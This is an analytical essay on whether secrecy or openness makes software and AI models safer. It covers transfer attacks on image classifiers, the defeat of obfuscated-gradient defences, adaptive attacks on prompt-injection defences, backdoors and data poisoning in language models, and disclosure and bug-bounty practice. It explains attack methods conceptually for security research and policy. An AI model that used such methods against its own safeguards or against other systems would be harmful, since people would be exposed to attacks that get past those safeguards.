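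Reconstructing a game's source code suits AI agents because software can check the result automatically, as the technology site TechSpot pointed out. An agent writes source code, compiles it, compares the resulting instructions with the original game's and tries again until they match. The same check should work on other programs if the agent has a copy of the program and a suitable compiler. The matching source code gives an attacker, or another AI agent, something readable to search for security flaws, though it doesn't show where they are.

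In Anderson's model, this lowers λ for attackers after outside testers have examined older programs without the source code. If λ falls from 5 to 1, an attacker's average time to find a flaw drops from 10,000 hours to 2,000 until the defenders test again. Products whose makers have gone out of business are worst off because nobody is left to repair them.

Vendors can also use AI, and they don't need to decompile their own programs. A vendor that had many agents search its source code before release would do most of its testing with access to the code, which was the case in the table where secrecy helped. The advantage would last only until attackers rebuilt the code, and a vendor that hid its code without testing it more would gain nothing.

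Decompilation requires a copy of the program, so it cannot be used on software that runs only on the supplier's computers, where outsiders see only its output.

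## Does secrecy make AI models harder to attack?

Most commercial AI models run only on the company's own computers, so attackers have no copy to study. AI companies therefore have a better case for secrecy than NXP had with a card that anyone could take apart. How much better depends on whether they hide the weights, the design of a safeguard, or the fact that a safeguard exists, and the evidence differs for each.

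### What an attacker gains from knowing more

Image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, are the simplest example. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker who wants to alter the picture invisibly can change each number only slightly, by 0.03 for example, and must decide which numbers to raise and which to lower.

A very simple image classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers "dog" if the total is above zero. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, changing one number by 0.03 moves the total by only 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the weights can make all 3,072 changes push the total the same way, which moves it by about 0.92. If the attacker picks directions at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by less than 0.02.

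An attacker can use a surrogate model to guess which way to change each number. If the guesses are right for 60% of the numbers and wrong for 40%, the wrong changes cancel two-thirds of the right ones. The remaining changes, a fifth of all those made, still move the total by about 0.18, roughly eleven times as far as random changes would.

An attacker without a model's weights can use queries to estimate which way to change each number in an input. They change one number, see whether the model's score rises or falls, and go on to the next. For an image made up of 3,072 numbers, this takes about 3,072 queries, while someone with the weights can get all the directions from a single calculation. More efficient methods need fewer queries, but each query is much less informative if the service returns only an answer such as "dog", without a score.

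In real models, the best directions change as the picture changes, so the attacker has to recalculate them after every small step. This makes having the weights a bigger advantage.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) describes transfer attacks as the most realistic of the three threats. Companies guard their weights and can limit each customer's queries, but a transfer attacker interacts with the target only once, to submit the altered picture. Query limits are less reliable than this suggests, though. The distillers whom Anthropic accused of using fraudulent accounts had found a way around per-account limits.

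### An experiment with 181 models

Fenaux and colleagues asked whether simply knowing if a target model has a defence helps an attacker. They assembled 181 image classifiers, some ordinary and others "defended", meaning that their developers had tried to make them resist altered pictures. One common defence is robust training, in which the developer alters pictures during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly.

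Eighteen of the models served as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. Some classified small pictures from CIFAR-10 into ten categories, and the rest classified larger pictures from ImageNet into 1,000. The researchers used each surrogate to alter pictures with nine published attacks, then counted how many the targets misclassified. For each set of pictures, they used three defended surrogates, which an attack with full access had ranked as the weakest, the middle and the strongest.

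| Target | Errors with no attack | Errors, undefended surrogate | Errors, defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 20.7–28.2% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 19.4–21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 29.6–32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 31.8–32.7% |

On average across the nine attacks, an attacker did better with a surrogate that matched the target, whether defended or undefended. Against undefended targets, undefended surrogates beat the best defended ones by 49.20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 25.05 on ImageNet. Against defended targets, even the least successful defended surrogate beat the undefended ones, by 4.61 and 1.71 points. Robust training presumably makes a model rely on different features of a picture, so a model tends to share its mistakes with others of the same kind.

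The more effective attacks gained much more from matching the surrogate to the target. One of them, VNI-FGSM, raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 3.4 points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 points with the middle defended surrogate. Two of the weakest attacks, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better against defended ImageNet models with an undefended surrogate. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were.

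The attacker did not need to know how strong the defence was. The researchers took ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the weakest to the strongest, used each as a surrogate for attacking the others, and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's strength and the success of the attacks prepared on it. A company that has already said its model is defended would therefore give little extra help, at least to this kind of attacker, by publishing how well the defence scores.

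### What is it worth to hide one fact?

Since matching helps, a defender may gain by keeping the attacker guessing. Fenaux and colleagues measured the gain with game theory. In their game, the defender chooses whether to use a defended model and the attacker chooses which kind of surrogate to use. The attacker wants the error rate to be as high as possible and the defender wants it as low as possible, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss (a zero-sum game). These are the error rates for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet:

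| | Defender uses an undefended model | Defender uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker uses an undefended surrogate** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Attacker uses a defended surrogate** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Suppose first that the defender announces whether its model is defended. The attacker then uses a surrogate of the same type, and gets 58.16% against an undefended model or 36.41% against a defended one. The defender therefore picks the defended model.

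Now suppose that the defender hides its choice and uses an undefended model with probability *q*. The attacker can expect one of these error rates:

Undefended surrogate: 58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 30.01 + 28.15*q*

Defended surrogate: 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*) = 36.41 − 1.57*q*

The attacker will use whichever surrogate gives the higher figure, so the defender does best by making the two equal. That happens when 29.72*q* = 6.40, or *q* = 21.5%, and both surrogates then give the attacker 36.07%. Deliberately using an undefended model helps the defender because an attacker who expects a defended model uses a defended surrogate, which does slightly worse against an undefended one.

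Hiding the choice lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, from 36.41% to 36.07%. Using the defence lowers it far more, since an announced undefended model would have had an error rate of 58.16%.

The bluff doesn't always work. When the same attack is run on CIFAR-10 with an undefended surrogate, the error rate is 85.55% for an undefended model and 15.68% for a defended one. With a defended surrogate, the rates are 29.82% and 29.47%. The defended model has the lower error rate in both cases, so the defender gains nothing by bluffing. It should always use the defended model, and it loses nothing by announcing this.

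Across the nine attacks and two image datasets, secrecy helped the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. A real attacker would also choose the attack that works best in each case. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed for this, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

Even this small gain does not require the company to hide its policy. Fenaux and colleagues let a defender announce only "always defended" or "always undefended", but a defender could also announce the odds of each. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that in a zero-sum game a player loses nothing by publishing the odds of a random choice, which follows from a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, you can safely tell your opponent that you will choose at random and pick each option a third of the time, though not that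 you will play rock.

The company could disclose that it sends a random 21.5% of pictures to an undefended model. An attacker who read this would find that both surrogates give 36.07% and be no better off. Only the outcome of each random draw has to stay secret. Like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, that outcome is easy to replace, because the company can make a new draw for every picture.

Real attackers also have costs, such as time and the risk of arrest, so their gain is not exactly the defender's loss. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) makes the same point about games in which a defender must choose which targets to guard. Conitzer finds that in games that are not zero-sum, announcing the best odds still doesn't hurt the announcer, provided that an opponent who is indifferent between two replies picks the one that suits the announcer. Announcing them can even help, for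 example if attackers who learn how often the guards patrol decide to stay at home.

### How far does the result reach?

Fenaux and colleagues treat their result as a sign of a general conflict between transparency and security. The direction of the effect is plausible, because an attacker can't be worse off for knowing more, but its size is less certain. A gain of 0.34 points is 17 of the 5,000 pictures in the ImageNet test. For a single model tested on that many pictures, chance alone would typically shift an error rate of 36% by about 0.7 points. Averaging over many models reduces some of this noise, but several of the smaller gains could still be due to chance.

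The game also leaves out honest users. Defended ImageNet models get 28.3% of unaltered pictures wrong, compared with 24.2% for undefended ones. If every mistake counts equally, the announced defence prevents at least as many mistakes as it causes against VNI-FGSM only when attackers have altered at least 16% of the pictures the model receives. A mistake that an attacker has chosen usually does more harm than an accidental one, so a company might reasonably defend its model at a much lower rate of attack. These considerations matter far more to the decision to defend a model than the third of a percentage point gained from secrecy.

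The benefit of secrecy depends mostly on the assumption that the attacker can't query the target. On CIFAR-10, pictures altered by the Admix attack using an undefended surrogate fooled undefended targets 96% of the time and defended targets 17% of the time. Suppose an attacker sends five such pictures and concludes that the target is undefended if it gets at least three wrong. If those averages held for every model, the attacker would correctly identify whether the target was defended, which is what the company was hiding, more than 96% of the time. A company can prevent this by choosing at random between the defended and undefended models for each picture, since past choices don't help predict the next one. A fixed choice would not stay secret for long.

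Chatbots are even further from the conditions of the experiment, which tested image classifiers and hid one yes-or-no fact. Chatbot users send queries all day, and a refusal immediately shows them that a safeguard exists. The study therefore gives a company little reason to conceal that a language model has safeguards. The researchers suggest that a random mixture of several dissimilar defences might gain much more than their bluff did, which is reasonable, but they did not test it in this study.

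### Defences that failed once someone understood them

Hiding how a safeguard works is more common than hiding that it exists, and research on image classifiers provides a good test of whether hiding the workings helps. In the years before 2018, researchers proposed many defences that seemed to withstand even attackers with full access to the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of them, all from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven only hid the gradient, the signal attackers use to find small changes that fool the model, and left the model vulnerable to those changes.

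A defence can hide the signal by accident. For example, if a filter rounds every number in a picture to the nearest tenth before the picture reaches the model, a tiny change usually makes no difference, so the attacker's calculation finds no useful direction. A slightly larger change can still alter how a number is rounded and cause the model to make a mistake. Other defences altered each picture at random, which made the signal different every time. Others passed the picture through such a long chain of calculations that the signal faded to nothing or grew without limit.

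Athalye and colleagues designed an attack for each kind of defence. They substituted a smooth approximation for any step that had no usable slope when calculating how to change the input, and they averaged the slope over many runs when the defence was random. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

A model with one randomised defence still classified 32.8% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack its developers tried. They dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues then reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

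Hidden signals can harm the defender, as another defence shows. It rewrote each pixel in a coarser code and, combined with robust training, seemed to keep 80% of answers right under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, whereas robust training alone kept about half of them right. The code had therefore made the model easier to attack, although the developers believed it had made the model much safer. It had weakened the attack they used in training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

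The developers had already cut the score from 80% to 67% with pictures they altered using a different model, without the target's weights. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. When the attack with more information does worse, something is probably hiding the signal the attacker needs rather than removing the weakness.

The two defences that performed as well as their developers claimed both used robust training. Athalye and colleagues reproduced attacks on them but could not lower the scores the developers had reported. Those scores were modest, but they didn't depend on the attacker not knowing how the defence worked.

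This history could support an argument for secrecy. Athalye and colleagues could break each defence because they knew how it worked and had the model's weights. The developers of one defence, which rebuilt pictures from small patches of clean ones, told Athalye's team that it might be stronger against somebody who did not know the exact process. This is probably true for a while, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out that a weak design doesn't work, so its owner may go on trusting it.

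As a compromise, Athalye and colleagues recommend that a developer who claims a defence works should assume at least that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training method and can query it. The weights and the random draws may stay secret. A company can test its defences on that assumption without publishing anything. Publishing the general design of a safeguard that passes should add little risk, while a failure shows the company that it was relying on obscurity.

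Language-model defences have mostly failed against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), only one defence held, a filter that checked the model's answers in separate code. The attacking program in the 2026 tests improved its attempts by observing the target's responses. By Swire's reasoning, a secret design gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying like this.

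### Weights, data and pipelines

Zingg and colleagues reviewed research on how each kind of openness affects attacks on language models. They conclude that open weights in particular, but also open data and open pipelines, can make attacks more successful or reduce the resources they require.

The case for secrecy is clearest for model weights. Attacks that use the weights can outperform the best attacks that rely on queries. An attacker with the weights can also cheaply retrain the model until it no longer refuses, which is simpler than fooling it. The developer can't prevent this by limiting queries, filtering answers or closing accounts, because the model is running on somebody else's computer.

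The image studies give a rough estimate of how much protection secret weights provide. With full access, Athalye and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 classifier without robust training get every picture wrong. Under the same limit on changes, the best transfer attack in the study by Fenaux and colleagues fooled undefended targets 98% of the time, so secret weights gave them almost no protection. Defended models benefited more. A well-known classifier with robust training got 53% of pictures wrong when the attacker had full access, while the best transfer attack produced an average error rate of 29% on defended targets. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that secret weights help mainly when a model already has a sound defence.

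Secrecy also protects a company less when other developers publish similar models. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that attacks developed on open models can work on other models, sometimes even unrelated ones. A company can't prevent this by keeping its own weights secret, and a company that publishes its weights exposes its competitors to part of the risk.

Open training data poses a narrower risk. Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages that were scarce in their training, probably because they have learned enough of the language to answer but not enough to recognise the harm. An attacker could look up these languages in published data, which would save some effort, but one who can query the model could also find them by trying a few dozen languages. Developers can reduce the weakness by including more languages in the training that teaches a model to refuse.

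Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the training data itself. Whoever controls one of those pages can later replace its contents with something harmful, which then reaches anyone who trains a new model from the list. This risk comes from publishing the addresses without the data, and it doesn't affect the model the developer has already trained.

An open pipeline can reveal how a developer filters its training data. Someone who wants to plant harmful text on the web can then write it to pass the filter. This is a good reason to keep the filter's exact rules private, because removing dangerous material before training is one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer has released the weights. The developer can still disclose that the filter exists and what it is meant to remove. Zingg and colleagues also find some evidence that attackers do better when they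 have access to the separate safeguards that check a model's inputs and outputs.

Other parts of the pipeline are safer when they are public. A malicious employee can corrupt a model by changing the order of its training data, without adding any bad documents. Outsiders can look for this only if they can read the code that loads the data. Published models also sometimes come with malicious code, which readers can find as they would in any other open-source program.

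The review gives no estimate of how much each kind of openness adds to the danger and recommends that future research measure it. In the many cases where attackers already succeed just by sending queries, publishing more can't raise the success rate by much and mainly makes the attack cheaper. The savings still matter to an attacker with little money, but less to a state agency.

### Who goes looking for the flaws?

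All of this evidence concerns what happens once somebody attacks, but secrecy also affects who chooses to look for weaknesses. Park and Park (2026) modeled that choice in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* and reached the opposite conclusion from Fenaux and colleagues. Sunoo Park also wrote *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* with two other researchers.

In the model, people with different levels of skill choose which system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad hackers exploit or sell them. Examining a closed system takes time and effort, while examining an open one takes none. Bad hackers usually earn more from a flaw than good hackers do.

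Suppose a flaw earns an honest researcher $1,000 and a criminal $20,000, and studying the closed system takes $5,000 worth of work. An honest researcher who cares only about the reward won't study it. A criminal with an even chance of being first to find a flaw can expect $10,000 and will study it. In this case, secrecy reduces the number of people studying the system, but those who remain are criminals. They may even prefer closed systems because they face less competition.

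Park and Park prove that, when there are enough hackers, making a system open rather than closed makes honest hackers more likely to find a flaw first and criminals less likely to. There must be enough hackers because a closed system that nobody examines is safe. The number need not be very large, though. If five people on average would examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%.

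Both game models can be right. Fenaux and colleagues measure how often an attack succeeds when the attacker has already chosen the target and no one else is looking for flaws. Park and Park examine who finds a flaw first, but leave out the possibility that openness makes a particular attack more likely to succeed.

Besides publication, their definition of openness includes promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith and paying them for what they report. A company can do both while keeping its weights secret. That would make it less legally risky or more rewarding for honest researchers to examine the system, without giving criminals white-box access.

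The model is hard to apply to AI mainly because of how it measures security. Park and Park count a system as safer when an honest person finds the flaw first, because they assume that the finder can get it repaired. Developers often can't repair a language model quickly or completely. An honest discovery may then warn people about a weakness, but it remains there for others to find.

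## Does openness make AI models easier to repair and to trust?

Openness helps software when outsiders find a flaw, the maker repairs it, users install the repair, and anyone can check that the program matches its published source code. Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that each of these steps is harder for a language model, even a fully transparent one. If they are right, publishing a model does less good than publishing a program, whether or not it also helps attackers.

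### Reading a model is harder than reading code

Programmers write source code so that other people can read it. Someone who wants to know how a program checks passwords can find the lines that do it and see whether they are wrong. A model's weights are billions of numbers that training has adjusted together. They contain no such lines, and nobody can yet reliably predict from them how the model will behave.

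People can read the training data, but there is too much of it to read in full. Reading AI21 Labs' 1.2 trillion tokens at five a second, day and night, would take about 7,600 years. Software can search the text for a particular name or exam question, but it helps much less when nobody knows what the flaw looks like.

The problem is worst when someone has planted a flaw. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write safe programs until an unusual phrase appears, and then add a security hole. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which a few poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, and some research in which the poisoned text did not appear word for word in the data. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that, in theory, someone could plant a backdoor that nobody could detect even by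 inspecting the weights. Even if an inspector found poisoned documents, the developer could say that a stranger had put them on the web.

Inspection still has some use. Existing detectors catch some poisoned models, although they often fail when the poisoning has no trigger. Attackers also struggle to interpret the weights, so they can't be sure what a poisoned document will do. Much of what researchers know about weaknesses in closed models comes from experiments on models with public weights. Buyers can also search a model's published training data for the questions in a published test to find out whether the model had seen the answers.

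### Repairs, and who installs them

Most software repairs change a few lines of code, but a developer can't use that kind of repair to stop a model from explaining how to make a poison. The developer can train the model on more examples of refusals or try to make it forget the subject. According to Zingg and colleagues, both methods are unreliable and sometimes only make the flaw harder to detect. Only retraining the model from scratch is sure to remove a known flaw, and that costs too much to do after every report. Even then, a model trained only on harmless text can still produce something harmful, because it composes new text.

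A company that runs the model on its own computers can also block a type of request, filter the answers, limit how often people ask and close accounts. These measures leave the flaw in the weights but make it harder to reach, and the company can apply them to every customer at once. In that respect, a hosted chatbot is easier to repair than a program that millions of people must update themselves. The difficulty of repair is therefore a strong argument against publishing weights, but a much weaker one against publishing information about a model that stays on the company's computers.

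People have a reason to install software updates because the updates protect them. The same is true of some repairs to AI models. A shop could hide an instruction on a product page that makes a shopping agent buy a more expensive item, and the agent's owner would want that flaw repaired. But when someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, the victim is usually somebody else, so the user has little reason to install a repair. Suppose a million people have downloaded a model that will help to design a biological weapon, and all but one of them install a safer version. The repair fails if the exception is the person who wanted the weapon, because that person can still use the original version.

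A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall an old version. It also has no established way to update downloaded copies, and an update may not work on a copy that a user has retrained. Zingg and colleagues conclude that, before publishing the weights, a developer must test the model on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

Honest users benefit because nobody can recall published weights. In 2026, US export controls temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can't lose access that way, and it can add its own safeguards.

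### Does the model match its published source?

Many software projects now use reproducible builds. Anyone can turn the published source code into a program under controlled conditions and compare the result, bit by bit, with the program the maker distributes, and any difference shows that something is wrong.

The equivalent test for a model would be to train it again from the published data and pipeline. Few organisations could afford to, and the new weights would almost certainly differ from the old ones even if the developer had been honest. One reason is that computers round their results, so the order of a calculation matters. For example, a computer that keeps four digits rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, so adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Training splits very long sums among many chips, which may finish in a different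 order each time, and every small difference affects later adjustments to the weights.

A dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset alongside weights that it had trained on something else. Researchers have shown how an outsider can verify the training of a model with a billion weights, but the method isn't yet efficient enough for the leading models. Secure hardware could also certify the training, but so far it has worked only on a small scale.

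Zingg and colleagues compare what users must take on trust in three cases:

| | Closed model | Fully transparent model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What users must take on trust** | The company serves the model it advertises, trained it safely, added nothing malicious and won't change its behaviour | The weights came from the published data and pipeline, and the data hide no backdoor | Little in principle; in practice, that reviewers were thorough and the tools used to build the program are sound |
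| **What users can check** | Its answers and its test scores | Also the code, the data, the model's internal activity and, by partial retraining, some of the training | The code, and whether the program matches it |
| **What a dishonest developer must do** | Keep the answers looking normal and pass any required audit | Also hide the tampering in the published files | Make malicious code look harmless to reviewers and automatic tests |

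Full transparency still limits what a developer can do unnoticed. Someone who runs their own copy of a model knows that the company hasn't swapped it for a cheaper one, but a customer of a closed model can't rule out such a swap.

Zingg and colleagues doubt that the risk of exposure deters dishonest developers much when lies are so hard to detect. They may underrate the other ways a lie can come out. A developer that publishes a false dataset has made a specific public claim, which a former employee or a court case could show to be false without anyone retraining the model.

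A fully transparent model may also be trained partly on text from models that are not transparent. In the later stages of training, NVIDIA's Nemotron models learn mathematics and coding largely from answers that language models wrote. A model can pick up undesirable behaviour from the model that wrote its training text, and publishing that text doesn't reveal how another developer made the model that wrote it.

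### Where the two sides disagree

In their report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues appear to take the opposite view. They write that experience in computer security strongly suggests that security through obscurity "will not work for AI". They would make general information about risks public, especially risks already demonstrated in other models. They would give details of a particular vulnerability first to the companies that can repair it and only later to everyone else.

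Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different ideas of what a company would publish. Zingg and colleagues write about weights, training data and pipelines. Bommasani and colleagues mainly want information about a company's practices, which it could provide without releasing the model.

Neither group favours publishing everything. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that public weights may make misuse easier. Zingg and colleagues think that what a developer releases should depend on who will use the model. People who want to run and adapt a model themselves need the weights, but may gain little from the data and pipeline. A closed model may suit users with little technical skill, who can't take advantage of openness but could be harmed by attacks it makes easier. In a country that requires a government audit, the developer could publish everything or give only the auditor access.

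The main dispute is over how much the history of software proves about AI models. Bommasani and colleagues don't test the comparison in detail, and Zingg and colleagues show that it fails when a flaw has no reliable fix. The rule of telling the developer first assumes that the developer can fix the flaw. If no reliable fix exists, delaying publication gives the developer time it can't fully use, while publishing a working attack puts people at risk.

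Keeping an unrepaired flaw entirely secret would still be a mistake, because people who know about it can protect themselves. Suppose a firm learns that hidden text in an email can take control of an AI assistant. The firm can decide not to let the assistant both read email and make payments, even without knowing the exact text.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division, "open design and closed exploit details". A company would publish a system's design, test methods and main hazards, but would share the exact prompts that defeat the safeguards, and the thresholds at which the filters act, only through trusted channels. The researchers work for Red Hat, which sells open-source software, and they too rely on the history of software to argue that openness makes systems safer.

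They also want each repaired hazard numbered and entered in a public log. In their invented example, a health chatbot gives dangerous medical advice when users ask about celebrity wellness trends. The company makes a separate safety filter more sensitive to such questions, tells the chatbot to refer these users to a doctor, and records the changes in the log. The repair doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so it works only because the company runs the whole system.

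The log entry also names the trick. That does little harm if the repair works, but a slightly different celebrity question might still get through, and an attacker who read the entry would know where to start. For a weak repair, the company could use the log to warn users about "dangerous medical advice" and tell only other developers which kind of question caused it.

### Bug bounties and flaw reports

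Outsiders have already prompted some repairs. Researchers found that ChatGPT would reveal personal details when asked to repeat a word, and they worked with OpenAI to get the flaw fixed before publishing it, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025). OpenAI and Google also changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues showed how to extract a model's last layer. In both cases the companies controlled access to the model. But blocking a prompt doesn't remove memorised text from the weights.

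Reporting a flaw doesn't always lead to a repair. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of how 264 AI companies deal with such reports, mentions another team that told several companies that a single invisible change to how text was encoded could mislead their language software. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. For their own study, Piao, Li and Woods looked for bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and for other published policies or contact addresses.

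Ninety-six of the AI companies (36%) had no channel for reports, and only 48 (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI. Of the Fortune 100, America's largest companies by revenue, 72% run bug bounties. The gap is more than the 8 points between 64% and 72%, because some AI companies with a channel offer only an email address and no reward.

The policies that did address AI covered some flaws much more often than others:

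| Type of flaw | How often policies accept reports |
|---|---|
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 17% |

Companies are most willing to accept reports of model extraction, which threatens their own trade secrets. They are much less willing to accept reports of jailbreaks and harmful output, although most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned harmful content. Self-interest is one possible explanation. Another is that jailbreaks are easy to find and hard to repair, so a company that paid for each report could spend a great deal without making its model much safer. It could still accept the reports without paying for them. The study covers what companies promise and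 does not measure how many flaws they repair.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and researchers from Stanford and a dozen other institutions proposed a coordinated system for reporting AI flaws. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people who found a flaw either emailed the developer and heard no more about it, or posted it on social media, and neither ensured a repair. The researchers recommended a standard report form, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a central body to pass on reports and track what developers did about them.

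AI needs such a body because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations could subscribe to the subjects that concern them, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. Companies other than the developer may also need to know about a flaw. Bommasani and colleagues point out that if an image model readily produces child abuse images, the suppliers of its training data should check whether their collections contain real ones, and companies that build products on the model should test those products too.

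A year later, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 ways of reporting AI flaws. Only three accept anonymous reports. The forms have between seven and 53 questions. Most ask for the model's name but not its version or how the person accessed it, details developers need to make a repair. The researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. They suggest that competition discourages sharing. If so, commercial secrecy leaves some companies' customers exposed to a flaw that another company already knows about.

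Longpre and colleagues then built a common form for reporting flaws, after consulting 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form has six required questions and lets people send one report to many recipients. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their comments improved the wording. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

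A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also attract thieves. The new system reduces this risk by not storing reports itself and letting each person choose who receives them. The recipients still have to protect their copies, possibly for years if a flaw has no good repair.

Legal protection for researchers who test AI models would probably burden companies less than any of this. Many companies' terms of service forbid the tests that reveal safety flaws, so a researcher who reports a flaw risks losing an account or facing a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, wants the law to require a safe harbour.

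A safe harbour need not protect everyone who describes an attack as research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends limiting it to people who follow agreed rules, report their findings responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information. Companies can promise this protection in their own terms of service without waiting for legislation.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

AI companies now also find flaws in other people's systems. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical and as old as the methods. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing how or exactly when they found the flaws. They say there is no immediate threat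 to the public.

Post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers, can already replace the affected cryptography. They use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses, but organisations need time to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years and now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods today would help attackers immediately, while most defenders could not switch any faster with the details than with just a warning.

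Five days earlier, Anthropic had published other cryptographic findings in full, including an attack on certain lattice problems that underlie some post-quantum cryptography. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, so attackers could not use it against today's systems, but cryptographers could study it and choose stronger designs. The company had good reason to treat the two sets of findings differently.

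Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to prepare, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that mathematical discoveries are unlikely to stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that people trust cryptography because others have spent decades trying to break it. She has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. If the companies had not looked for the weaknesses, the weaknesses would still exist and the defenders would have had no warning.

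Withholding the methods prevents independent cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are and whether the proposed remedy is enough. An eavesdropper who has stored encrypted messages may also be able to read them later, even if the sender has since switched encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI give a date for moving their own systems but none for publishing the methods. Coordinated disclosure normally ends in publication, and a public deadline would give slower organisations a reason to hurry.

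## Can the law force a company to publish a trade secret?

A legislature can order a company to disclose information it won't disclose voluntarily. If the information is a trade secret, an American company can argue that the order is unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", and courts apply the same rule to the states. Publication destroys a trade secret, so if the secret is property, a law that makes its owner publish it may be a taking. The government could still require publication if it paid for the secret, but few states would want to compensate every developer.

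### Monsanto's pesticide research

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property that the government may not take without compensation. Before Monsanto could sell a pesticide, it had to send the Environmental Protection Agency research on the product's safety. Federal law let the agency publish some of that research and consult it when assessing rivals' products. Monsanto objected to both.

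The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the research, because Congress had changed the rules twice.

| Date of submission | What the law said about secrecy | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | It promised nothing | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Companies could mark trade secrets, and the agency had to keep them confidential | Yes, if the agency broke that promise |
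| From October 1978 | The agency could publish safety research | No, because Monsanto knew this and applied anyway |

The three periods differed in whether Monsanto could reasonably expect the government to keep its research secret, though the research could be equally valuable and secret in all three. Even for the middle period, the Court did not stop the agency from using or publishing the research, because Monsanto could claim payment afterwards.

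### Tobacco recipes and drug prices

When a regulation reduces the value of property without seizing it, courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about New York's refusal to allow an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The factors are how much the rule costs the owner, whether it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. For a disclosure law, the last factor includes what the public gains from the information. The factors have no fixed weights, though in Monsanto's case the company's expectations were decisive.

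In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston used these factors to strike down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients. The law required companies to give the state a list of the additives in each brand, in order of quantity, and the state could publish the lists if that might reduce risks to health. The lead opinion reasoned that publication would destroy the value of recipes the companies had spent heavily on and always kept secret. It also found little evidence that publishing complete recipes would improve anyone's health.

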